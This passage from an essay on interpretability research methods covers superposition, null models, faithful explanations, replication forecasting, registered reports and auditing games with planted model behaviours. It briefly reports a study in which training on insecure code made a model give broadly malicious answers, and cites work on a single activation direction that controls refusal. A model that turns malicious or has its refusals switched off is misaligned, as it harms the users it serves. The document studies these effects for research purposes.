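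Some of the disagreement is about where superposition occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the shared list of activations that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons that Cammarata studies, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference. A legible neuron therefore doesn't disprove superposition elsewhere. Nor does a neuron that responds to several things prove superposition, since *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways this can happen.

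Contrary evidence also comes from InceptionV1 itself. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split some confusing neurons in the model's early layers into clearer features and revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons. According to Leiphone, Cammarata found the opposite, with SAE features responding to a wider range of things than the original neurons. Blind judges could compare SAE features with neurons on the same layers and images, using a definition of "clear" that both sides accepted beforehand.

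Other researchers disagree about how much this changes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes several of them. One called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

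testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on their closed models. Some of those companies are already interested. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition of Goodfire or a partnership with it, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

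The evidence is strongest for a modest version of Cammarata's claim, that individual neurons are much more useful than most researchers believed in 2023. It is weaker for the claim that 90% of them have one main function, and weaker still for the idea that superposition is unimportant. Behavioural tests could not have settled any of this, because the dispute is about how models work inside.

### How many discoveries had a recorded expectation?

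None of these five findings was preceded by a published forecast giving a named audience's probabilities. Two had a useful written record of another kind. The chess researchers had a database of human games and the grandmasters' first answers. Cammarata was contradicting his own published work and interpretability scores from 2023, although those scores used different methods and cannot be compared directly with his 90%. Verse planning has only the researchers' later account of what they had expected, and the other two findings have no comparable record.

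Five well-known cases cannot show how often interpretability produces discoveries, because people remember them for being striking. A fair tally would cover projects chosen before anyone knew the results, such as everything a group of laboratories began in a particular year, and would include those that found nothing. Forecasters would predict the results before hearing them, and a separate team would spend the same amount of time looking for the same things using only behavioural tests.

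The tally would also need to specify the exact wording of each claim, because "Claude 3.5 Haiku planned this rhyme" and "language models plan their rhymes" are different discoveries. Ma and Rui found evidence against the second and did not test the first. Finally, the tally would need to include the number of projects attempted, since five discoveries would be an excellent record for 20 projects but not for 2,000.

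## Which findings are more often wrong, the expected or the surprising?

Surprising findings are probably wrong more often, because people can get excited about a result that was unlikely to be true in the first place. But people can also accept a false explanation because it matches what they already believed, and an error that everyone expected is harder to notice.

### Explanations that make sense

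Suppose an investigator wants to know why an essay-grading model gives some essays high marks. Her sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds 200 features that are more active on those essays. Most, such as features for semicolons or the names of rivers, mean little to her, but one seems to track length, which she already suspected mattered. She reports that the grader rewards length, and her readers believe her because it makes sense.

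If each of the 200 features has a 2% chance of looking like a length feature by accident, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. She was almost certain to find one whether or not the grader rewards length, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. She also can't count the feature's plausibility as evidence, because she chose it for being plausible.

Another SAE might have given a researcher a different list of features. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4% of features had a close one-to-one match in a second SAE trained on the same model. Which feature she picks also depends on her. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts and priors that the interpreter starts with.

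Leaving the choice to a language model may not help. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a puzzle from human psychology in which the player must discover a hidden rule about three-number sequences by proposing sequences and hearing whether they fit. Someone who suspects that the numbers must rise by two learns little from trying 8, 10, 12, because that sequence would also fit if the numbers only had to rise. The models often chose tests like this. Prompting them to look for sequences that would prove them wrong raised the share of puzzles they solved from 42% to 56%.

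*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the confusion between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which show how the model really reached its output. In one example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the model's reasons. The false account may be worse than no explanation, because the judge will rely on it.

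Jacovi and Goldberg think people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model wouldn't need one. Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't help either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

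Choosing the most sensible-sounding explanation is especially risky when the model is doing something foolish. If a grading model rewards paragraph breaks, the faithful explanation sounds silly, and "it rewards clear structure" sounds much better. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn against scoring explanations by how well they match human ideas of the right answer. They don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

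### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A simple way to test a method is to apply it to a model with nothing to find. In the best-known early example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image model's trained weights with random numbers and produced its saliency maps again. Some maps still looked convincing, but a map that barely changes when the model loses everything it has learned can't show what the model learned. Few people now use such maps to explain language models, but researchers have since applied the same test to many newer methods.

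*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

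Méloux and colleagues did something similar with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. They point out that a standard correction for multiple tests would remove that significance.

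A probe trained on the random model's activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A random network still turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different numbers, and a probe can learn the difference. A statistical correction doesn't help, because the activations do contain the information, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had worked out the sentiment. A probe on a trained model therefore has to beat a probe on a random one, not just chance.

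Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of various sizes, some with trained weights and some with random ones. A language model described what activated each feature. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, its judgments were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones. They were little better than chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared.

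The usual reply is that trained and random models have different features. Many features from random models respond to a single token, and "responds to this token" is a very easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues themselves found evidence of this difference. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, but not in random models. Anthropic researchers had also reported in 2023 that description scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in their smaller models.

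Other measures separate the two better. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on an ordinary model did better than those trained on a random one on most measures and worse on one. The reply is therefore largely right, and Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't show that SAEs miss what trained models learn. Their result does show that a high average description score is poor evidence of a discovery. A feature that tracks an abstract idea across many words is better evidence, because random models don't seem to produce such features.

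### Explaining a model without its history

People can also misread a trained model because they see only the result of training. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra calls explanations that ignore the training process creationist. Her example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans believed that the host bird was honoured by its guest and fed it out of hospitality. This explanation fitted what they saw, but once people considered how the behaviour had evolved, it seemed more likely that the host was being tricked.

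Something similar could happen with language models. Researchers have found that words close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar activations, which suggests that the model represents grammar. But words like "football" and "match" are close in the structure and also often appear together, so the model may only have learned which words are common neighbours. Both explanations fit the finished model. Saphra thinks the training history supports the grammar explanation for some models, because they learn short-range patterns first and then learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from familiar phrases.

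She nearly made this mistake herself. Her coauthors had found that text classifiers trained from different random starting points fell into separate clusters, which handled new data differently. They suspected that training could trap a model in one cluster, but one cluster might have been an earlier stage that its models would leave with more training. The team looked at versions saved during training and found that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it, although some others moved to the better one.

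Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several saved versions of a model. She acknowledges that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a particular property, don't need this, and that causal claims also need experiments. Outsiders can follow her advice only if a developer releases the saved versions, as Pythia's developers did.

### Surprising results that are false

The risk with a surprising finding is different. Suppose researchers test many hypotheses and report those that pass. The share of reported findings that are true is

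share true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

Here the prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, power is the probability that a true one passes the test, and the false-positive rate is the probability that a false one does.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 surprising hypotheses are true. If the tests have a power of 0.8, 40 of the 50 true hypotheses will pass. If the false-positive rate is 0.05, about 48 of the 950 false ones will also pass, so only 46% of the reported findings will be true. If half of the hypotheses had been true, 94% of the reported findings would be true.

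Selective reporting makes this much worse. A researcher who tries seven independent analyses of a false hypothesis, and reports any that supports it, has about a 30% chance of getting a false positive. The table shows the share of findings that are true at both false-positive rates.

| Prior | False-positive rate 0.05 | False-positive rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 73% |
| 5% | 46% | 12% |

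Trying more analyses would also make true hypotheses more likely to pass. But at the higher false-positive rate, only 15% of the surprising findings would be true even if every true hypothesis passed.

An interpretability researcher can easily try seven analyses, because changing the layer, the prompts or the measure takes minutes. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of measure alone can change which components of a model look important.

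*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this way of thinking famous. Ioannidis argued that a finding is less likely to be true when studies are small, when researchers have more freedom in their analysis, and when few of the relationships a field tests are real. Critics thought he was too pessimistic. In a reply with the same title, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims were more common than many people thought, but objected that his model let even the best studies provide only modest evidence.

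Their objection matters for surprising findings because the formula is a form of Bayes' rule. Power divided by the false-positive rate is the likelihood ratio, which is 16 in the first column of the table and 2.7 in the second. A much more demanding test, with the same power but a false-positive rate of 0.001, would raise the ratio enough that 98% of findings would be true even with a prior of 5%. So surprising findings are unreliable only when the evidence for them is ordinary. These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody knows what share of the surprising hypotheses in interpretability are true.

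### Can forecasters tell which results will fail?

Replication projects in the social sciences provide some data. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of four projects that repeated published experiments, mostly with larger samples. Before the results were known, other researchers estimated the chance that each finding would replicate, then traded contracts that paid out if it did. The final price served as the group's forecast.

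Of the 103 findings, 49% replicated. The market prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings, and the average survey answers were for 66%. Someone who predicted that every finding would fail to replicate would have been right 51% of the time. The average market price implied that 63% would replicate, so the forecasters were too optimistic.

A much larger programme had similar results. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of 164 papers replicated, and two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures. Three automated methods were not consistently effective. Automated forecasts did better in a later public competition, although Andrew Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2026) reports that only 8 of the 15 teams in the final round beat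 a forecast of 50% for every claim.

The forecasters could see how strong the original evidence was, so they may have been spotting weak evidence more than unlikely claims. Their judgments therefore don't establish that surprising results fail more often. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* compared those judgments with a simple forecast based on each claim's original p-value, which measures how easily chance could have produced the result. The simple forecast was right 76% of the time, the survey 72% and the market 69%.

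Researchers made worse predictions when they had no earlier result to go on. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that 39 participants could predict the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses. That sample is small, though, and the experts who forecast how hard online workers would type did well without an earlier result. The replication studies are only indirect evidence that surprise is a warning sign. A direct test would have people rate how surprising each claim is before they see any data, then compare claims with equally strong evidence. Including interpretability findings would be useful, since nobody seems to have run a forecasting project like this for them.

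### Comparing the two errors

If the evidence is equally good, the formula implies that an expected finding is more likely to be true than a surprising one. But the evidence often isn't equally good, because people tend to check a result less carefully when they expected it.

If a method returns the expected explanation 80% of the time whether or not it is true, its likelihood ratio is 1. If half of such explanations are true beforehand, half of the ones it reports will also be true. That is only slightly better than the 46% for surprising findings from a sound test, but the sound test raised the probability from 5%, while this method left it unchanged.

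The prior in the formula is the share of hypotheses that are true, which may differ from how confident people feel. The replication forecasters expected 63% of findings to hold up, but only 49% did. If interpretability researchers are similarly overconfident about explanations that make sense to them, expected findings will be wrong more often than those researchers think.

False findings probably also last longer when they are expected. A surprising claim gives other researchers a reason to try to refute it, whereas an expected one can stand for years. If Cammarata is right, people's misreading of the evidence for superposition lasted that long. An expected finding can also make a bad tool look good. If the investigator's SAE would have given her a length feature for any grader, she might still count that feature as a success, and then trust the tool when it produces something strange.

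### Rivals, null models and uncertainty

The same precautions help with both errors. A researcher should list other explanations that could account for a result, test the method on a case where the proposed explanation is false, and report how uncertain the conclusion is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the basic requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation.

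A null model is a case where there is nothing to find. The investigator could create one by shuffling the marks among the essays, then search for features again and see how closely the best match tracks length. If she does this 20 times and the real marks give a stronger match than every shuffle, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. This would be evidence against a chance match, but the grader might still be rewarding something that usually comes with length. To test that, she would have to pad some essays.

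Méloux and colleagues list several other null models, including networks with random weights in only one part and partly trained networks. A fully random network shows whether a result depends on training at all, while a partly trained one can show when the result appeared. Many of these tests take little compute because they don't require training a new model, and some need only one extra run.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* shows why it is useful to compare results with a null model. In experiments with limited computing power, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed activations well enough that they seemed to have finished learning. But SAEs trained from different starting points had features that were hardly more alike than random ones, with similarity within 1.5% of the null model's.

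Comparisons with null models can mislead too. *SAEBench* warns that these comparisons can be unfair because even simple probes do worse on a random model, which changes what the scores mean. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already present in the text, in which case an SAE could be correctly describing a simple computation. If an explanation of a trained model scores no better than one of a random network, it isn't specific to what the model learned, but it may still be true.

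Stricter tests also miss more discoveries. Suppose the researchers with 1,000 surprising hypotheses lower the false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.005 without collecting more data. In a typical test, power would fall from 0.8 to about 0.5. They would report about 5 false findings instead of 48, and 84% of their findings would be true. But they would find only 25 of the 50 true hypotheses instead of 40. Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false finding does and how easily someone else could correct it.

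Even the strictest test leaves some uncertainty. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their experiments differed in ways that made the results impossible to compare. Méloux and colleagues argue that such conflicts are common because a network may have several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour. Even if researchers accept only the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour, many incompatible circuits may qualify.

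When more than one explanation fits, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them. This is more honest but less satisfying to read, and it may be of little use to someone who has to decide which part of a model to change. More varied experiments can rule out some explanations, but they take more time and computing power.

They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. This seems right, since the investigator loses nothing by looking through 200 features for ideas. She needs a null model only once she claims one of them explains the marks.

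## What reviewers and funders could change

Comparing results with null models, testing rival explanations and running replications all take time. Researchers are more likely to do this work if reviewers and funders reward it.

### What publication rewards now

Orgad and colleagues want to judge findings by the decisions they lead to, but they think publication rewards new methods instead. Conferences can accept an interpretability paper because its method is new, without asking what anyone could do with it, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on an established benchmark, but interpretability researchers haven't agreed on such a standard.

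Orgad and colleagues cite a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, where 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. That figure may understate the problem, since these papers were submitted to a workshop on actionability. But it includes papers that only one reviewer flagged. If three reviewers judged each paper independently, each would have had to flag only about 8% of papers to produce that total.

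Citations give a more favourable picture. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) mapped the citations of more than 185,000 papers connected to two major language processing conferences. They counted any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems as "interpretability and analysis". Most citations of this work came from outside the category, usually as background. But of the outside papers they examined that drew heavily on one of its ten most cited works, over a third proposed new methods. However, 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside the category were not strongly influenced by any work inside it. Interpretability has helped people build things, but many of the field's best-known advances seem to have drawn little on it. The data stop in 2023 and leave out the blog posts and machine learning conferences where much of the work on model internals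 appears.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people. Those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than the other respondents did. The interpretability researchers may know the work better, or the others may read only its most successful papers.

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) found that surprising papers get more citations. They used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents to build a model that predicts which keywords will appear together and which journals a paper will cite together. A paper counted as surprising if the model gave its combination of keywords or journals a low probability. The biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to reach the top 10% for citations. Those with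 the most surprising mix of cited journals were four times as likely, and those with both were about five times as likely.

A score based on a paper's keywords and the journals it cites measures how unusual its subject is, not how unexpected its results were. If an experiment had come out the other way, the paper would probably have had the same keywords and cited the same journals, so its score would not have changed. Prizes also follow a different pattern from citations. Nobel-winning papers had unusual keywords but cited a more conventional mix of journals than average, perhaps because prize committees belong to particular disciplines. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, a study of 17.9 million papers, found that the most cited work was mostly very conventional with a few unusual combinations, a pattern an author could imitate without discovering anything.

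Reviewers sometimes reward surprise directly. Betley and colleagues' paper on emergent misalignment found that training on insecure code made a model broadly malicious. In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* for the paper, one referee cited the "very surprising" result as a reason for the paper's significance, and later recommended acceptance. Another referee first called the result "an unexpected generalisation effect" but doubted its importance. In a second report, this referee wrote that it "isn't surprising", because Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. Betley and colleagues replied that a model that stops refusing harmful requests is different from one that gives malicious answers to harmless ones, and that they had compared the two.

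The second referee may not have changed their mind, since "unexpected" could have meant only that nobody had trained the model to behave that way. But this referee had already mentioned the research on refusals in the first report, so hindsight bias is a possible explanation. The editor had no forecast from the referee to check.

### Collecting forecasts first

An editor could send outside researchers a paper's question and method, with a list of possible results, and ask them to assign each result a probability. Reviewers would receive these forecasts with the paper and could use them to calculate how surprising the actual result was.

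Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, suggest a simpler measure. They call an experiment surprising if a reasonable fraction of experts, closer to 20% than 99%, would predict its result incorrectly. They also tell reviewers not to reject a paper just because it didn't surprise them personally. This is good advice because, if 20% of experts would have been wrong, there is a 51% chance that all three reviewers of a paper would have been right. With ten reviewers, the chance is about 11%.

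The main difficulty is timing. By the time Betley and colleagues answered their second set of reports, their preprint had been public for more than seven months and had 72 citations, so few suitable forecasters would still have been unaware of the result. Authors would therefore have to arrange forecasts before posting a preprint, and an editor would have to trust that nobody had leaked the result. Large conferences also receive too many papers to find ten forecasters for each, so they might ask for forecasts only when authors claim that a result is surprising.

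Funders have an easier task because they normally decide before the results exist. A funder could collect forecasts from the applicants and from outsiders when it awards a grant, then compare them with the results when the work is finished. This would also show which applicants predict their own results well.

### Accepting a paper before its results exist

In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers collect any data. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and says that more than 300 journals now offer it. Authors can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but can add exploratory analyses afterwards. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* explains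 that the format removes the incentive to produce exciting findings whether or not they are credible.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Even if every hypothesis tested were true, studies with a power of 0.8 would support only 80% of them. The ordinary papers are therefore very unlikely to be a complete record of what psychologists tried, unless their studies were unusually powerful.

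These figures also show that registered reports can be more informative than ordinary papers. Someone who knew only the two success rates would gain an average of 0.24 bits from learning whether an ordinary paper supported its hypothesis, and 0.99 bits from learning the same about a registered report. The results of registered reports are harder to guess, even though reviewers can't select them for being surprising.

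The format may not explain the whole difference, because authors may choose it for hypotheses they doubt. Another comparison comes from parapsychology. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found significant results in 16% of studies whose plans the researchers had recorded in advance, and in 46.6% of other experiments published over the same period. Most scientists don't believe in psychic abilities, so the second figure suggests how often researchers can find an effect that isn't there.

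Some evidence counters the worry that registered reports will be dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. The higher rigour may be because more careful researchers prefer the format, although half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), which reviews the research in psychology, still describes the evidence as limited.

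Anyone can run an experiment on a public model in minutes, so an interpretability researcher, unlike most psychologists, could find out the answer first and then submit a plan that predicts it. Editors could make this harder by choosing the test model only after they accept the plan. Registering a plan also doesn't suit a search for something nobody has imagined, but a team could explore one essay-grading model freely, form the hypothesis that paragraph breaks raise marks, and then register a test on a second model.

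### A separate track for science and replication

Nakkiran and Belkin want machine learning conferences to create a subject area for experimental science, with its own best-paper award. They complained in 2022 that the main conferences had no place for experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application, so reviewers often asked for one or the other.

Their proposed track would accept surprising experiments even if nobody could explain the results. It would also accept papers that refute a conjecture or show that it holds more widely, and papers that turn a common intuition into a precise claim and test it. They acknowledge that most readers will find this last kind unsurprising. Reviewers would judge each paper on its claims, so they couldn't reject one for lacking surprise if it never claimed to be surprising.

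Nakkiran and Belkin say that publishing an unsurprising experiment does little harm, while suppressing a surprising one does serious harm. This is probably right when both experiments are sound. Publishing a surprising result that is really an artefact can also do harm, though, so reviewers should give a paper the benefit of the doubt about whether its result is surprising but not about whether it is true.

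A separate track could also publish replications. Lan and colleagues observe that checking other people's work, which they call "cleaning work", brings little prestige and does little for researchers' careers. They mention one group, Second Look Research, that produces open replications of interpretability and AI safety research. But hiring committees might treat papers in that track as second-rate. A funder could reduce this problem by setting aside part of each large grant to pay another team to repeat the main result.

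### Funding challenges with a hidden answer

Funders could also pay for regular auditing games. The answer in these games is hidden from the researchers, which makes it hard to pass off a weak method as a strong one. Some of the MIB benchmark's test sets are already private.

The scoring should discourage false alarms. Suppose a team gets one point for a correct report and loses c points for a wrong one. It should submit a report only if its probability of being right, p, satisfies

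p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

If the funder wants teams to report only what they think is at least 80% likely to be true, it should set c at 4. The challenge also needs some models with nothing planted in them.

Teams may also learn the challenge designer's habits, such as the recurring name that gave away the invented documents in the game with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several groups should therefore plant the behaviours, using different training methods, and nobody should reuse a model after its answer becomes public. Funders would still need to support open searches of ordinary models for problems that no designer has thought to plant.

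### Reviewing papers after publication

Peer review usually ends when a paper comes out, but researchers often find problems later. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where anyone could add to the review at any time. It would collect replications, failed attempts, small corrections and other results that don't justify a paper of their own. As an example, they cite a comment on the forum LessWrong from someone who retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Other useful comments get lost in chat servers and social media threads.

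Researchers could also use the platform to propose guidelines, such as always running a particular test, and argue about them on pages that anyone could revise. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, it would mark the claims that relied on that assumption as doubtful and alert the people following them. This could be especially valuable for work with SAEs, where many claims may depend on the same flawed measure.

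Lan and colleagues hope people will contribute to the platform to earn public credit, the way programmers build reputations on Stack Overflow. They point to shared standards in other fields, such as the minimum information biologists report about gene-expression experiments. But those standards govern reporting, so they aren't evidence that researchers will volunteer to check one another's work. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no active users yet.

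If people do come, the platform will have to deal with spam and popular opinions that are wrong. Lan and colleagues suggest letting readers filter for verified experts, or having a language model check whether an argument supports its conclusion. But expert filters could hide a correct objection from an outsider, and language models tend to rate fluent arguments more highly. A funder could test the idea cheaply by paying a few researchers to review 50 influential papers this way for a year, then counting how many errors they found that the original reviewers missed.

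The platform could also help measure surprise. If researchers regularly recorded how likely they thought each claim was, anyone could later look up what they believed before a new result appeared.

### How people could game these changes

If reviewers reward surprise, authors will look for people who are easy to surprise. Evans and colleagues' demand for stronger evidence doesn't prevent this, so the editor or funder should choose the audience before seeing the forecasts. A machine learning conference would normally ask people who study similar models, while a government agency buying an essay grader might reasonably ask school officials.

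Authors can also make a result look more surprising by saying little about earlier work. *Nature*'s second referee complained that Betley and colleagues had cited the research on refusals without discussing what it implied for their findings. Even if the referee was wrong about its relevance, reviewers should ask whether earlier work made a result easier to predict. An editor could test this by giving half of the forecasters the closest earlier papers. If they gave the result a 60% chance and the others gave it 10%, its surprisal would be 0.7 bits for the first group and 3.3 for the second, so most of the second group's surprise would come from not having read those papers.

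Replication seems the most obvious kind of work to suffer if research is judged by surprise, since a second team that gets the same result will surprise few people. Reviewers can avoid this by rewarding experiments that could surprise people, whether or not the results do. If a hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true, and a test has a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the expected Bayesian surprise of the first test is about 0.12 bits. After a positive result, the hypothesis has a 46% chance of being true, and repeating the test has an expected Bayesian surprise of 0.48 bits, four times that of the original experiment.

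This calculation assumes that readers treat the first result with suitable caution. If they were already certain it was true, they would expect to learn nothing from a replication. Funders deciding which replications to fund should therefore ask how reliable similar findings have been, not just how confident people feel.

### A sample review form

A review form can have separate sections for surprise, evidence and usefulness. A hypothetical paper, "Paragraph Breaks Raise an Essay Grader's Marks", uses an SAE to get the idea, then tests it by adding paragraph breaks to 200 essays without changing any words. The marks rise by an average of 6 points out of 100. Adding the same number of blank lines at the end of each essay instead doesn't change the marks.

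| Part | Question | Scale | Entry for this paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectedness | What probability did the chosen audience give this result beforehand? | Surprisal in bits | Ten researchers who study automated grading gave a rise of at least 3 points a median probability of 15%: **2.7 bits** |
| Evidence | Could something else explain the result? | 0: no test; 1: a pattern only; 2: stronger than a null model; 3: an experiment rules out the main rivals; 4: an independent team repeated it | The experiment rules out length and extra blank lines, but the authors tested one grader and nobody has repeated the work: **3** |
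| Use | What could someone do differently? | 0: nothing proposed; 1: a vague suggestion; 2: a specific action; 3: the authors tested the action; 4: someone outside the project adopted it | The vendor could remove paragraph breaks before grading, but nobody has checked whether the marks would then agree better with teachers' marks: **2** |

The editor would collect the forecasts before reviewers saw the result. A journal might require a score of at least 3 for evidence, then accept a paper that also scored well on either of the other two parts. It would accept replications on their evidence alone. It would not add the three scores together, because a very surprising artefact could then beat a sound but expected finding.

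This paper would pass. A funder could also see from the form that the next studies to pay for are an independent test on another grader and a trial of removing the breaks. Forecasters who had read the first paper might give the independent test an 85% chance of success. A success would then have a surprisal of only 0.2 bits, but it would still raise the evidence score from 3 to 4.
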